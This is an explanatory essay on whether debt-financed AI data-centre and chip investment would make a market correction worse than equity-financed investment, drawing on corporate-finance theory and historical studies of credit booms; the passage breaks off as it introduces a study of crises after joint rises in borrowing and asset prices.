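# How the financing of AI investment shapes a correction

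## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Through 2024 the biggest technology companies paid for most of this equipment with cash from their existing businesses. Since then, as Stefan Hepp describes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, their spending has grown towards the limit of that cash. They now sell far more bonds, and loans and leases that do not appear as debt in their accounts pay for much of the construction.

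The claim is that the damage after a boom depends more on how the boom was paid for than on how far prices fall. When shareholders fund an investment that fails, they lose their money, and the loss mostly stops with them. Lenders are owed fixed sums whatever the investment earns, so borrowers who cannot pay go bankrupt or sell assets in a hurry, and lenders who have lost money may lend less to everyone else. *There is an artificial intelligence bubble* (Basco, 2025) makes the usual comparison between the American dot-com bubble, which ended in a fairly mild recession, and the property bubbles of the mid-2000s, which ended in a severe one.

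The finance scholar Aswath Damodaran (2026) applied this reasoning to AI in February, in *Data Update 7 for 2026*. He thinks AI companies are collectively overinvesting and that markets will have to correct. If shareholders had supplied all or most of the money, he writes, the correction would be painful for them but "its ripple effects will be limited". He thinks debt would spread the damage because of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders outside the banks and the public bond markets. Those funds would have to mark down their loans, and the result would be a kind of banking crisis caused by non-banks. The big technology companies borrowed $160 billion in 2025, but he judges that their cash flows make this safe. He sees the danger in smaller, less visible firms that cannot fund themselves. The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash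 could hit harder* reports that he later said on a podcast that an AI crash could hurt more than the dot-com bust, because debt pays for so much of AI's physical infrastructure.

Writers with little else in common agree that a bubble is more dangerous when credit finances it than when equity does. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* is reassuring. It argues that equity-financed bubbles around a new technology can bring real benefits, and that policymakers need not worry much unless the bubble feeds risk-taking elsewhere and AI comes to rely on bank credit. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* is grim because it argues that a credit bubble already underwrites the stock-market bubble.

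Some doubters accept the rule but deny that AI fits it. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Reuters in October 2025 that the AI boom "is not financed by debt", so shareholders would lose money in a crash but banks would not necessarily be harmed (Carrier Management, 2025). He reasons as Damodaran does but reads the facts differently. Haver Analytics also found that American companies as a whole were still funding much of their investment internally in the third quarter of 2025. UnHerd (2025) put banks' exposure to private credit at about $300 billion, which it described as rising worryingly fast but "not subprime". These judgements are now dated. By January 2026 the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) warned that debt financing had become more common and could amplify a shock, and in the first half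 of 2026 the largest cloud companies sold more bonds than in the whole of 2025.

A more basic objection is that losses on shares are harmful when they are large enough. The IMF points out that the American stock market is now worth 226% of annual output, compared with 132% in 2001, so even a modest fall could cut household spending noticeably. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* estimates that a crash on the scale of the early 2000s would erase about $33 trillion and could bring a significant recession through lost confidence and cancelled investment.

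In the severe case of Hepp's stress test, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, a figure he offers as an illustration and not a forecast, while lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion. That is roughly one dollar of lenders' losses for every hundred dollars of shareholders' losses. For the two to do equal harm, each dollar lenders lose would have to do about a hundred times as much damage as a dollar shareholders lose. That is a demanding requirement for the claim to meet, although debt can also do harm in other ways, for instance when a half-built project stops because nobody will renew its loan.

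The claim is about what would happen if a correction came, so someone who thinks AI shares are cheap can accept it. Whether AI is in a bubble is a separate dispute. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

### The financial terms

A hypothetical $1 billion data centre can illustrate most of the definitions. Its owners put in $300 million and borrow the other $700 million, in line with the 70% share of debt that Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives for data centres.

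The $700 million is *debt*. A contract sets the interest and repayment terms, and the lenders get no more than that if the data centre does well. The $300 million is *equity*, a claim on whatever is left after the lenders are paid. If the centre has $90 million in a given year after running costs and owes its lenders $60 million, the owners keep $30 million. In a year when it has exactly $60 million, the owners get nothing and have no right to more.

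*Default* means failing to make a payment the contract requires. The centre would default if it had only $50 million and the owners refused to add the missing $10 million. Damodaran stresses that a company that skips a dividend may see its share price drop, whereas one that misses a debt payment can face a lawsuit and bankruptcy.

*Refinancing* means paying off an old loan with a new one. The centre's $700 million loan might fall due after five years, when the owners have saved far less than that, so they need a new loan to repay it. If the building would sell for only $600 million by then, a prudent lender will not lend $700 million against it. The owners can then default on the principal even if they have never missed an interest payment.

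*Seniority* is the order in which claimants are paid. Lenders are paid before owners, and senior lenders before junior ones. Suppose the $700 million consists of $500 million of senior debt and $200 million of junior debt, and the centre sells for $600 million after a default. The senior lenders recover everything, the junior lenders recover half, and the owners get nothing. If the owners had paid the whole $1 billion themselves, they would have borne the entire $400 million loss from the same sale, and no lender could have forced them to sell. The total loss is the same either way, but the claim is that it matters a great deal that lenders bear $100 million of it when the centre is financed with debt.

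*Investment grade* borrowers are those that rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default, rated BBB or better. Microsoft, for example, has the top rating, AAA. A weaker company can earn the label for a particular loan by pledging contracts with stronger customers. Webull reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid roughly 15% interest on debt it raised in 2023 but under 6% on an $8.5 billion facility in March 2026. Long-term contracts with Meta and Microsoft backed the new loan, and three agencies rated it investment grade.

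The *credit spread* is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government borrowing for the same period. In *Is It a Bubble?*, the investor Howard Marks (2025) noted that 30-year bonds from Meta and Alphabet yielded at most one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds. A lender of $100 million earned at most an extra $1 million a year for bearing 30 years of technological uncertainty, and Marks questioned whether that was prudent. Spreads widen when lenders become more nervous, but not necessarily for every borrower. In *Data Update 3 for 2026*, Damodaran (2026) found that over 2025 spreads were flat or lower for highly rated companies and rose for those below investment grade.

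### Who pays whom

Five kinds of firm do most of the work of the buildout.

| Kind of firm | What it does | Main sources of money | Main payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker (Nvidia, Broadcom) | Sells AI chips | Hyperscalers, neoclouds | Its own suppliers |
| Hyperscaler (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) | Runs computing on the largest scale | Existing businesses such as cloud services and advertising, AI labs, bond buyers | Chipmakers, developers |
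| Neocloud (CoreWeave) | Buys AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents out their capacity | AI labs, hyperscalers, lenders | Chipmakers, interest to lenders |
| AI lab (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Develops leading AI models | Subscribers, businesses, investors | Hyperscalers, neoclouds |
| Data-centre developer | Puts up data centres and lets them | Tenants, lenders | Builders, interest to lenders |

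The five hyperscalers here are the ones Chicago Booth counts. The Bank of England counts six, so totals for "the hyperscalers" are not always comparable.

Hyperscalers used to own most of the buildings they used. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a property economist at Columbia Business School, describes how the cost of AI has pushed them towards leasing from developers, who raise the money elsewhere. For the landlord, a long lease works much like a corporate bond, as Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance explains, so landlords want tenants with very strong credit. AI labs have usually not qualified, so they rent capacity from a hyperscaler, which signs the lease. Money from a chatbot subscription passes from the lab to the hyperscaler, then to the developer as rent, and then to the developer's lenders as interest. If the lab stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes the rent.

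That buffer is missing from some newer deals. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns an asset and borrows against it, to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if they have to be sold for less than the outstanding debt. Hepp, of Chicago Booth, says this guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because a collapse in demand for AI chips would also hurt Broadcom's business.

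Nvidia has also supported its customers financially. In September 2025 it agreed, in a $6.3 billion deal, to buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell through early 2032, and Marks cites a report that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys or leases its chips. In such arrangements, called circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that commits to buy from it. These arrangements make the rows of the table less separate than they look. The lenders are also hard to separate. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that many projects depend on a few giant tenants, and pension funds, property trusts and infrastructure funds hold claims on the same few rent payments. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), concludes that where losses fall depends on who holds the claims as well as on who issued the debt.

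### Three meanings of "correction"

A correction is a large, lasting fall in the value of AI companies and assets, or in AI spending, after people lower their expectations. People use the word for a fall in share prices, a fall in spending or a wave of defaults. News reports tend not to distinguish between these, and much of the disagreement over how bad a correction would be comes from people having different events in mind.

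A fall in a company's share price does not in itself make the company miss a debt payment, and a data centre with a sound tenant can keep servicing its debt throughout a sell-off. Something close to this happened in 2026. The Bank of England's November report described a sharp fall in shares on worries about AI companies' prospects, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The Bank still expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double over the year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is only rough evidence that lending continued during the sell-off, because a yearly total could include a month of weak sales.

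AI spending can fall without defaults. A hyperscaler that decides to build fewer data centres keeps more of its cash, which makes its lenders safer and may even please its shareholders; Damodaran admires Apple for holding back. But a spending cut would probably lower some AI share prices, because chipmakers would lose sales. It could also harm the economy even if no lender lost money, because investment in AI infrastructure accounted for nearly all observed growth in American output by late 2025, according to Columbia Business School's account of Van Nieuwerburgh's work. Financing matters here mostly because it affects how abrupt the cut would be. The Bank for International Settlements warned, in a report quoted by Fortune (2026), that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of funds and a "protracted investment bust".

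Borrowers can default even while AI is thriving. Brian Judge, writing at interest.co.nz, notes that AI's revenues are uncertain while repayment schedules are fixed, so a busy data centre may still earn too little to service its debt. It could also fail because rental prices had dropped, or because faster chips had made its own worth less as collateral just when a loan fell due. Hepp expects such trouble to come slowly, through a series of failed refinancings and quiet restructurings, because many of these lenders do not depend on short-term funding that could be withdrawn suddenly. Share prices might barely move in response to the early cases.

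The order of events is also uncertain. Most versions of the claim start with a fall in share prices, which debt then makes worse. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky suggests in Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* that the borrowing could end the boom, since each new generation of chips brings another round of costs before the last has paid off. Ruth Yang of S&P Global Ratings says in the same article that private lenders have put a lot of thought into these loans, though she also sees a risk of overbuilding. If Kedrosky is right, the financing structure would affect whether a correction happens, as well as how much damage it does.

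## Why would a loss on debt do more harm than the same loss on shares?

Under ideal conditions, a loss on debt would do no more harm than the same loss on shares. In *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, Modigliani and Miller (1958) argued that a firm is worth what its assets can earn, and that the mix of debt and shares only determines how lenders and shareholders divide that value. These conditions are roughly that there are no taxes or bankruptcy costs, that everyone has the same information, and that investors can borrow as cheaply as firms. Testifying in a lawsuit, Miller illustrated the result with a pizza, which doesn't get bigger when it is cut into eight slices instead of four (quoted in Gifford, 1998).

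Suppose a firm owns data centres worth $10 billion, and their value falls to $6 billion because demand is lower than expected. If the firm has no debt, its shareholders lose $4 billion and it carries on. If it has borrowed $8 billion, the shareholders lose their whole $2 billion stake and the lenders lose the other $2 billion. The total loss is $4 billion in both cases, and the data centres can serve the same customers as before.

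Modigliani and Miller's proof rests on a trade that investors could make. Suppose that, before the fall, a second firm with identical data centres and no debt was worth $10 billion. If investors valued the indebted firm's shares at $2.5 billion, its shares and $8 billion of debt would together be worth $10.5 billion. Someone with a tenth of those shares could sell them for $250 million, borrow $800 million, buy a tenth of the debt-free firm for $1 billion and keep the remaining $50 million. They would still receive a tenth of the profits less the interest on $800 million, so their income would not change. Other investors would make the same trade until the two firms were worth the same.

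Shareholders in the indebted firm take more risk. A 10% fall in the value of the data centres costs them half their stake, but costs the debt-free firm's shareholders only a tenth of theirs. Debt makes the total loss bigger only if the firm then stops making good investments, the assets go to worse owners, or the loss spreads to people who had nothing to do with the loan. The theorem mostly leaves out these effects. Modigliani and Miller looked at one firm or industry at a time and assumed that the market price of any given income stream was set from outside, so the theorem doesn't cover a wave of selling that moves prices.

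### Good projects that nobody funds

Suppose that after the fall the firm could upgrade its data centres for $1 billion, and that the upgrade would add $1.5 billion to their value. The debt-free firm's shareholders would go ahead, because they would gain $500 million. In the indebted firm, the upgrade would lift total assets from $6 billion to $7.5 billion, which is still less than the $8 billion of debt. Its shareholders would refuse, because they would pay $1 billion and the lenders would get all the benefit. The shareholders would agree only if the upgrade added more than $3 billion, because the first $2 billion would go towards what the lenders are owed.

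Debt can lead a firm to turn down worthwhile investments, a problem called debt overhang. The finance economist Stewart Myers worked out the theory in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976). In his simplest case, a firm has one future project and no other assets. Without debt, it invests if the project's value exceeds its cost. With debt, it invests only if the value exceeds the cost plus the payment promised to creditors. Myers assumed perfect capital markets and no bankruptcy costs, so the waste arises because shareholders can decline to invest, not because of an expensive court case. He counted maintenance, advertising, research and staff training as investments of this kind, so a firm with debt overhang can run down for years without missing a payment.

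The obvious remedy is to renegotiate the debt. If the lenders cut their claim from $8 billion to $6.3 billion, the shareholders would spend $1 billion on the upgrade and end up with $1.2 billion, while the lenders would have $6.3 billion instead of $6 billion. Both sides would gain, so a single lender would probably agree. Hundreds of bondholders might not, since each does best by holding out while the others accept the cut. Myers also considered writing a duty to invest into the original contract, but concluded that this was practically impossible. Limited liability protects shareholders from having to put in more money, and the managers who estimate a project's value can always give a low estimate. A new lender might pay for the upgrade if it could be repaid first, but existing lenders often forbid that.

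Firms borrow despite this partly because almost all countries let them deduct interest from their taxable profits. A later paper by Myers describes the standard view that a firm borrows until the tax saving from a little more debt just offsets the added cost of possible financial distress. When it makes this choice, the firm has no reason to count the costs it would impose on other firms if it had to sell its assets in a hurry.

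### Forced sales and falling prices

If the indebted firm defaults, its lenders may sell the data centres, which are worth $6 billion to another company that knows how to run them. But as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1992, such companies belong to the same industry, so the same slump has hit them, and they may have heavy debts of their own. The only buyer with cash may be an outsider who would run the data centres less well and offers $4.5 billion. In this fire sale, the lenders lose $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

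Some of the discount in a fire sale can be a transfer from the lenders to the buyer. If a buyer who could run the data centres as well as anyone got them for $4.5 billion, that buyer would gain what the lenders lost. The economy is poorer only if the assets go to a less capable owner or stand idle.

The discount also depends on how much other firms in the industry have borrowed. Bernardo and colleagues (2021) note in *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* that a firm's expected bankruptcy costs rise when its peers take on more debt, because more firms will want to sell the same kind of asset at once and fewer will be able to buy. Each firm's borrowing therefore makes its rivals' assets less reliable as security. Firms can foresee this and borrow less, which is a partial safeguard.

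Falling prices can do harm even if nobody defaults. In the model of Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, lenders cannot force anyone to repay, so they lend only against land, and never more than the land will be worth when the loan falls due. The most productive firms have borrowed up to this limit. Then one bad season hits them:

1. The productive firms have less money of their own. They cannot borrow more, so they buy less land.
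2. With less land they earn less the next season, so they buy less again, and this continues for many seasons.
3. Less productive firms have to take up the spare land, which they will do only if it becomes cheaper to hold.
4. The price of land today reflects how cheap it will be to hold in all the seasons to come, so it falls immediately.
5. The lower price makes the productive firms poorer still, and they cut back further.

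In the basic model, most of the effect on the price of land comes from expected future seasons. Their effect is larger than the first season's by a factor of one divided by the real interest rate, which is fifty at a rate of 2%. Output also falls, because land has moved from more productive firms to less productive ones.

A simplified calculation shows the same pressure on the data-centre firm. Suppose its lenders require its debt to stay within 80% of the value of its assets, the level at which it starts. If prices fall by 5%, the assets are worth $9.5 billion and the shareholders' stake is $1.5 billion. To get back to 80%, the firm has to sell $2 billion of data centres and use the money to repay debt. The 5% fall has forced it to sell more than a fifth of its assets, whereas a debt-free firm would not have to sell any. These sales may also push prices down for other firms.

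I would not lean too heavily on this model for the comparison between debt and shares.

Kiyotaki and Moore assumed that firms could not raise money by selling shares, because a borrower could always walk away and leave shareholders without a dividend. They therefore show how an economy that runs on secured loans behaves, but not whether one that runs on shares would do better. The land in their model also lasts forever and is fixed in supply. The price of an asset that wears out, such as an AI chip, depends on fewer future years of use, so the spiral of falling prices and reduced borrowing should be weaker.

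American data also fit the model poorly. *Credit Cycles and Business Cycles* (2018), a St. Louis Fed study, found that between 1981 and 2012 unsecured business debt rose and fell with the economy and tended to move before it, while secured debt did not follow the cycle. Part of the reason may be that some loans rely on the resale value of particular assets and others on the value of the running business, a distinction Kermani and Ma (2020) draw in *Two Tales of Debt*. National totals do not rule out a spiral in a single industry whose lenders rely on resale value.

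### Dearer borrowing and weakened lenders

Lenders can also respond to a fall in asset prices by charging more for loans. A lender has to spend money to find out how a borrower's project is doing, so it charges more than the safe interest rate. The extra charge is larger when the borrower has less of its own money at stake. When asset prices fall, borrowers' stakes shrink and loans become more expensive. Firms then invest less, which lowers incomes and pushes asset prices down further. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist built this feedback into models of the whole economy in the 1990s and called it the financial accelerator.

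This can happen even to firms that can pay their debts. If the data centres' value falls only to $9 billion, the indebted firm is still solvent, but its shareholders' stake has halved. If its lenders want two more percentage points to renew the $8 billion of debt, the firm pays an extra $160 million a year. A firm with only $2 billion of debt would see its shareholders' stake fall from $8 billion to $7 billion, and its lenders would have little reason to worry. Debt-free firms can be affected too, though to a lesser degree, since a company whose value has dropped may also find it harder to raise new money.

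The lenders may have borrowed too. A bank might have $100 billion of loans, funded by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of its own capital. If it loses the $2 billion on the data-centre firm, it has $98 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital. If it has to keep capital at 10% of its loans and cannot raise more, it must cut its loans to $80 billion. That removes $18 billion of lending, much of it to firms that have nothing to do with data centres.

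A lender that has not borrowed passes losses on to its investors much as a company passes them on to its shareholders. *Money Manager Capitalism and the Growth and Spread of Ponzi Finance* (Tymoigne, 2026) reports that about 80% of private debt funds are closed-end, so investors cannot take their money out until the fund winds up. Other funds allow some withdrawals, and their managers have considerable discretion over the stated value of loans that nobody trades. That makes a run possible. If a fund values its loans at $10 billion when they are really worth $8 billion, and investors with a quarter of the fund leave at the stated value, they take $2.5 billion. The remaining investors have claims of $7.5 billion but only $5.5 billion of assets. Their loss grows from 20% to 27%, so everyone has a reason to leave early. Limits on withdrawals slow such a run, but they also trap investors who need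 their money.

### How borrowers become fragile

The American economist Hyman Minsky thought that good times produce this kind of fragility. He sorted borrowers by whether their income covers the payments they owe, and Credit Writedowns' *What is this "Financial Instability Hypothesis" by Hyman Minsky really about?* (2012) briefly defines his categories. Suppose the data-centre firm pays 6% interest on its $8 billion loan and has to repay a tenth of the loan this year. It owes $480 million in interest and $800 million in principal.

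| Type of borrower | What its income covers | Example: yearly income | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Interest and principal | $1.4 billion | The firm pays everything from income |
| Speculative | Interest only | $600 million | The firm needs new loans to repay old ones |
| Ponzi | Not even the interest | $300 million | The debt grows by at least $180 million a year |

A loss-making company funded entirely by shareholders fits none of these types. It has no lenders to pay, so it can keep going until its shareholders' money runs out.

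Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, argued that long prosperity moves an economy from mostly hedge borrowers towards speculative and Ponzi ones. As projects succeed, lenders and borrowers accept thinner margins of safety. The boom can then end without an outside shock, because speculative borrowers are in trouble as soon as lenders hesitate. Minsky recognised that this drift is not automatic. A firm could end up taking less risk than it had planned if unexpected profits covered payments it had meant to refinance.

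Tymoigne thinks that private credit has been moving in the direction Minsky described, citing looser lending standards and new loans that cover the interest on old ones. He disputes the prevailing view, which is that the market is small, at $2.6 trillion, that borrowers have large cushions of shareholders' money, that loan terms let lenders step in early, and that few borrowers default. Low default rates are weak evidence, because lending a firm the money for its interest postpones a default. The cushion is a better argument, because if the data-centre firm had borrowed $5 billion instead of $8 billion, its lenders would have lost nothing in the fall to $6 billion.

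### What can be said for debt

A fall in share prices also does harm. Households own shares directly and through pension funds, and they spend less when they feel poorer. Economists usually put this wealth effect at a few cents a year for each dollar lost. At three cents, the $4 billion loss would cut spending by $120 million a year. The effect is smaller when rich households own most of the shares, since they change their spending less, and when people expect prices to recover. Financing the firm with debt does not remove the wealth effect, because the lenders' $2 billion also belongs to somebody, often pension savers.

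In Stefan Hepp's illustration, shareholders lose roughly a hundred dollars for each dollar that lenders lose, so even a spending cut of a few cents per dollar of share losses adds up. The bank example suggests how the lenders' one dollar could still do as much harm. Each dollar the bank lost removed nine dollars of lending. If a third of that lending would have paid for spending that nobody else was willing to finance, spending falls by three dollars, the same as a cut of three cents for each of the shareholders' hundred dollars. These assumptions are generous to the claim. The lender must have borrowed nine-tenths of its money and be unable to raise more capital, and the comparison is between a one-off fall in spending and a cut by households that may last for years. For a closed-end fund with no debt, the fall in lending would be close to zero instead of nine dollars.

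Debt can also prevent waste. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with spare cash tend to spend it on projects that make their company bigger but not more valuable, and that having to pay lenders leaves them less to spend. Suppose the upgrade would cost $1 billion and add only $700 million in value. Managers of the debt-free firm might do it anyway, but the indebted firm could not raise the money. Debt blocks good projects in the same way, so its overall effect depends on whether good or bad projects are more common. An industry that has overbuilt probably has plenty of bad ones.

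But discipline can fail when a firm already owes more than its assets are worth. Suppose $1 billion of the indebted firm's remaining $6 billion is cash, and its managers can bet it on a venture with a one-in-five chance of returning $4 billion. The bet loses money on average, but the shareholders would still like it, because success would make the firm worth $9 billion and leave them $1 billion, and failure would cost only the lenders.

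Default can also move assets quickly to an owner who will use them well. A company that buys the data centres for $6 billion can make a profit at lower rents than one that paid $10 billion. If it has no old debt, it will also make the $1 billion upgrade that the previous shareholders refused.

### When debt matters most

The benefit of a new owner depends on how quickly ownership changes. While courts and creditors argue over who owns the data centres, nobody who could approve the upgrade stands to gain from it. If the dispute lasts two years and the data centres lose a fifth of their value each year, their value falls from $6 billion to $3.84 billion. Land would lose much less value during a slow bankruptcy.

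Short loans can prevent overhang, but they can also force many firms to sell at once. In Myers's model, overhang disappears if the debt falls due before the firm has to decide on its project, because the lenders take over a firm that cannot pay and then invest themselves. This solution works for one firm with capable lenders. If many firms in an industry have to renew their loans in the same bad year, even solvent ones may default, and their assets all come up for sale together. A firm with a twenty-year loan could keep paying out of its rents and wait for a recovery, but its overhang would last longer.

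Specialised collateral makes those sales worse. Many tenants could use an ordinary warehouse, but a building designed for the power and cooling needs of one kind of chip suits few buyers, most of them in the same business as the seller.

How much the lenders themselves have borrowed probably matters most for people outside the industry. If the bank in the example had kept capital at 5% of its loans instead of 10%, the same $2 billion loss would have forced it to cut lending by $38 billion instead of $18 billion. A fund with no debt and no early withdrawals would not have to cut its lending, and if it held a long loan against an ordinary building, its loss would do little more harm than the same loss on shares.

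## Have credit-financed booms really ended worse?

Economists have good evidence that housing booms end worse when bank lending grows quickly alongside them, but the evidence for share-price booms is weak. They disagree about business borrowing, the kind AI involves. Its effect seems to depend on who the lenders are, whether share prices are soaring at the same time, and how well a country's courts deal with failed firms.

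### Bubbles and bank lending since 1870

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged Bubbles*, tested whether credit-financed booms end worse, using yearly data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 rich countries. The data start in 1870 for the best-documented countries and end in 2013. The researchers needed such a long record because any one country has had only a handful of crashes and financial crises.

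Economists have no agreed definition of a bubble. This study counts a price rise as a bubble when the price, adjusted for inflation, climbs more than one standard deviation above its usual trend in that country and then falls by more than 15% over three years. The standard deviation measures how far the price normally strays from its trend. Requiring a fall excludes price rises that lasted because the underlying business had improved. Across all countries, the rule identifies 98 share bubbles and 41 housing bubbles, including American shares in 1927–29 and 1998–2000, Japanese shares in 1987–90 and American houses in 2005–07. The rule can't identify a bubble early because it requires the fall, but it suits a study of what happens after a correction.

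Credit here means loans from banks, savings banks, credit unions and building societies to households and non-financial businesses. Credit growth during an economic expansion counts as high or low depending on whether it was above or below the country's own average.

Of the 166 recessions in their record, 46 had a financial crisis within two years of starting. Since the Second World War, 37 recessions have followed a bubble in shares alone, and 7 of those (19%) involved a financial crisis. Another 25 followed a housing bubble, with or without a share bubble, and 14 of those (56%) did. Of the 26 recessions without any bubble, 2 (8%) involved a crisis.

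The study also estimated the effect of faster lending on the chance that a recession comes with a financial crisis. The effect was clear after a housing bubble. After a share bubble alone, it was about a third as large (0.18 against 0.54 on the same scale) and too small to distinguish from zero, and in the postwar data it was slightly negative.

They measured the damage using local projections. Starting from the last year before output began to fall, they recorded how much output per head had changed after one year, two years, and so on up to five. For each of the five intervals, they ran a separate regression to estimate how much worse the change was after a bubble, depending on whether lending had been growing fast or slowly. Together, the five estimates trace the typical path through a recession and recovery. The regressions also allow for differences between countries and for growth,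 investment, inflation, interest rates and the trade position when the recession began.

The table adds each estimated bubble effect to the path of an ordinary recession, as the paper's charts do. The figures show output per head relative to its level just before the recession, in per cent.

| What came before the recession | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 5 years, postwar data only |
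|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bubble | +0.8 | +3.2 | +7.1 | +8.2 |
| Share bubble, slow lending growth | −1.5 | +0.2 | +4.7 | +7.3 |
| Share bubble, fast lending growth | −1.2 | −1.3 | +3.4 | +6.6 |
| Housing bubble, slow lending growth | −0.9 | −0.5 | +3.1 | +3.9 |
| Housing bubble, fast lending growth | −4.3 | −3.3 | −1.5 | +0.6 |

A housing bubble with fast lending growth is by far the worst case. Five years on, output per head is still below where it started and about 8.5 percentage points lower than after an ordinary recession.

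Fast lending makes much less difference after a share bubble. The shortfall after five years is 3.7 points with fast lending and 2.4 with slow lending, a gap of 1.3 points, and each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5. In the postwar data the shortfalls are 1.5 and 0.8 points, and neither is distinguishable from zero. These numbers exclude the effect of fast lending by itself, which the regressions estimate separately. A simpler version without the extra controls includes that effect, and its gap is 2.3 points, still within the margin of error. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016), which summarises this work, leaves out all data from 2007 onwards and reports no statistically significant difference between share bubbles with fast lending and those with slow lending.

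The housing result holds when the authors drop the years between the world wars, when they drop the global financial crisis, and when they allow recessions with a financial crisis to follow a different path from other recessions. Without the interwar years, share bubbles look somewhat less harmful, because the data no longer include the slump after 1929.

### What bank lending leaves out

The obvious difference between these worst cases and AI is the type of asset. Jordà and colleagues explain the gap between houses and shares by noting that most people need a mortgage to buy a home, but few savers borrow to buy shares. When house prices fall, millions of indebted households cut their spending together. But most people who own AI shares owe nothing on them, and the debts belong to the companies.

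*Leveraged Bubbles* measures all bank lending in a country, and mortgages had grown to nearly 60% of it by the late 2000s. A country could therefore fall into the "share bubble, fast lending growth" group because its banks were lending freely to home buyers, even if the companies whose shares were soaring borrowed nothing. The paper compares booms by how fast a country's bank lending grew, whereas the claim about AI depends on whether debt or shareholders paid for the investment.

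The measure also omits bonds and loans from investment funds, which pay for much of the AI buildout. The paper describes its figures as a lower bound on the credit boom before 2008, because lending outside the banks was large in some countries. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the bond market in the late 1990s, and a count of bank loans would exclude that debt too.

These gaps don't show that debt is harmless in a share bubble. If some heavily indebted booms were misclassified as "slow lending", the two groups would look more alike than they really are, and the study would understate the harm. But anyone who cites the study to argue that debt would make an AI correction much worse is relying mainly on evidence from housing.

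### Business debt and the recessions that follow

Three of those economists later joined Martin Kornejew to study business debt. In *Zombies at Large?* (Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues, 2021) they added up bank loans, corporate bonds and other business borrowing in the same 17 countries, and tracked household debt separately. For each of 150 business cycles, they measured how much business debt and household debt had each grown relative to the economy in the five years before the recession. They then used local projections to track output per head.

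Business debt made little difference to output after a recession. After a rise in business debt of ten percentage points of GDP, which is large by historical standards, output per head five years after the recession began was 4.2% above its starting level, compared with 4.0% in more normal times. After an equal rise in household debt, it was 0.1% below its starting level.

These near-zero estimates are fairly precise. For a very large business borrowing boom, of about 14 percentage points of output, the margin of error allows for a loss of roughly half a percentage point of output per head after five years, but not much more.

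The authors also checked whether averages hid any harm. Debt might matter only in severe recessions, so they estimated the path of the worst fifth. Business debt made no difference there either, although household debt did. Business debt also made no difference in recessions with a financial crisis, or in countries where it was already high. Investment after a business debt boom was no weaker than usual, which does not fit well with the theory of debt overhang.

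They argue that the owners and lenders of a struggling business can usually settle because both gain from it, and that if they don't, someone else takes over the assets. A household that loses its income still owes the full mortgage, and no new owner can take over its members' ability to work.

### How much the bankruptcy rules matter

If that explanation is right, business debt should do more harm where settling is difficult. To test this, the authors scored how well each country's bankruptcy system works. For 1978 to 2003 they used an index of lenders' legal rights, and for later years a World Bank survey that asks lawyers and judges how much of a loan lenders would recover in a standard case. They then ranked the countries on a ten-step scale and repeated the analysis on 65 business cycles.

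Recoveries after business debt booms looked normal where bankruptcy worked best. Where it worked worst, they were almost as slow as after household debt booms, and investment fell and stayed low for years. In the published version, Jorda, Kornejew and colleagues (2022) also link costly bankruptcy procedures to the survival of "zombie" firms, which cannot pay their way but whose lenders keep them going to avoid admitting a loss. When they paired the bankruptcy score with household debt instead, the score made no difference, as one would expect if business bankruptcy rules explained the gap in recoveries.

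Countries may reform their bankruptcy laws after a bad recession, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The authors therefore use only the part of each country's score that its legal tradition can explain, since most countries adopted their legal tradition centuries ago. Countries with English-style common law tend to have cheaper and quicker bankruptcy than countries whose law descends from Roman law. The result held up, and the gap between good and bad systems was larger with this method.

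This test is weaker than it may sound, because only four of the 17 countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) have a common-law tradition, and those four differ from the rest in many ways besides their bankruptcy courts. If their labour markets also recover faster after a recession, for example, some of that difference would show up in the test as an effect of bankruptcy law.

The finding is mildly reassuring for AI, because so much of the construction is in the United States. But the scores are for an ordinary business with ordinary assets. A court case that counts as quick for a hotel may still be slow for AI chips, which lose much of their value in a few years. Several lenders with separate claims on a building, its chips and its tenant's rent may also struggle to agree on a settlement that a single bank would accept.

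### When share prices and business debt rise together

The evidence most worrying for AI comes from *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), in which Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues measured how often a financial crisis follows when borrowing and asset prices have both risen quickly. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted bonds as well as loans, so their measure of borrowing fits AI better than one limited to bank lending.

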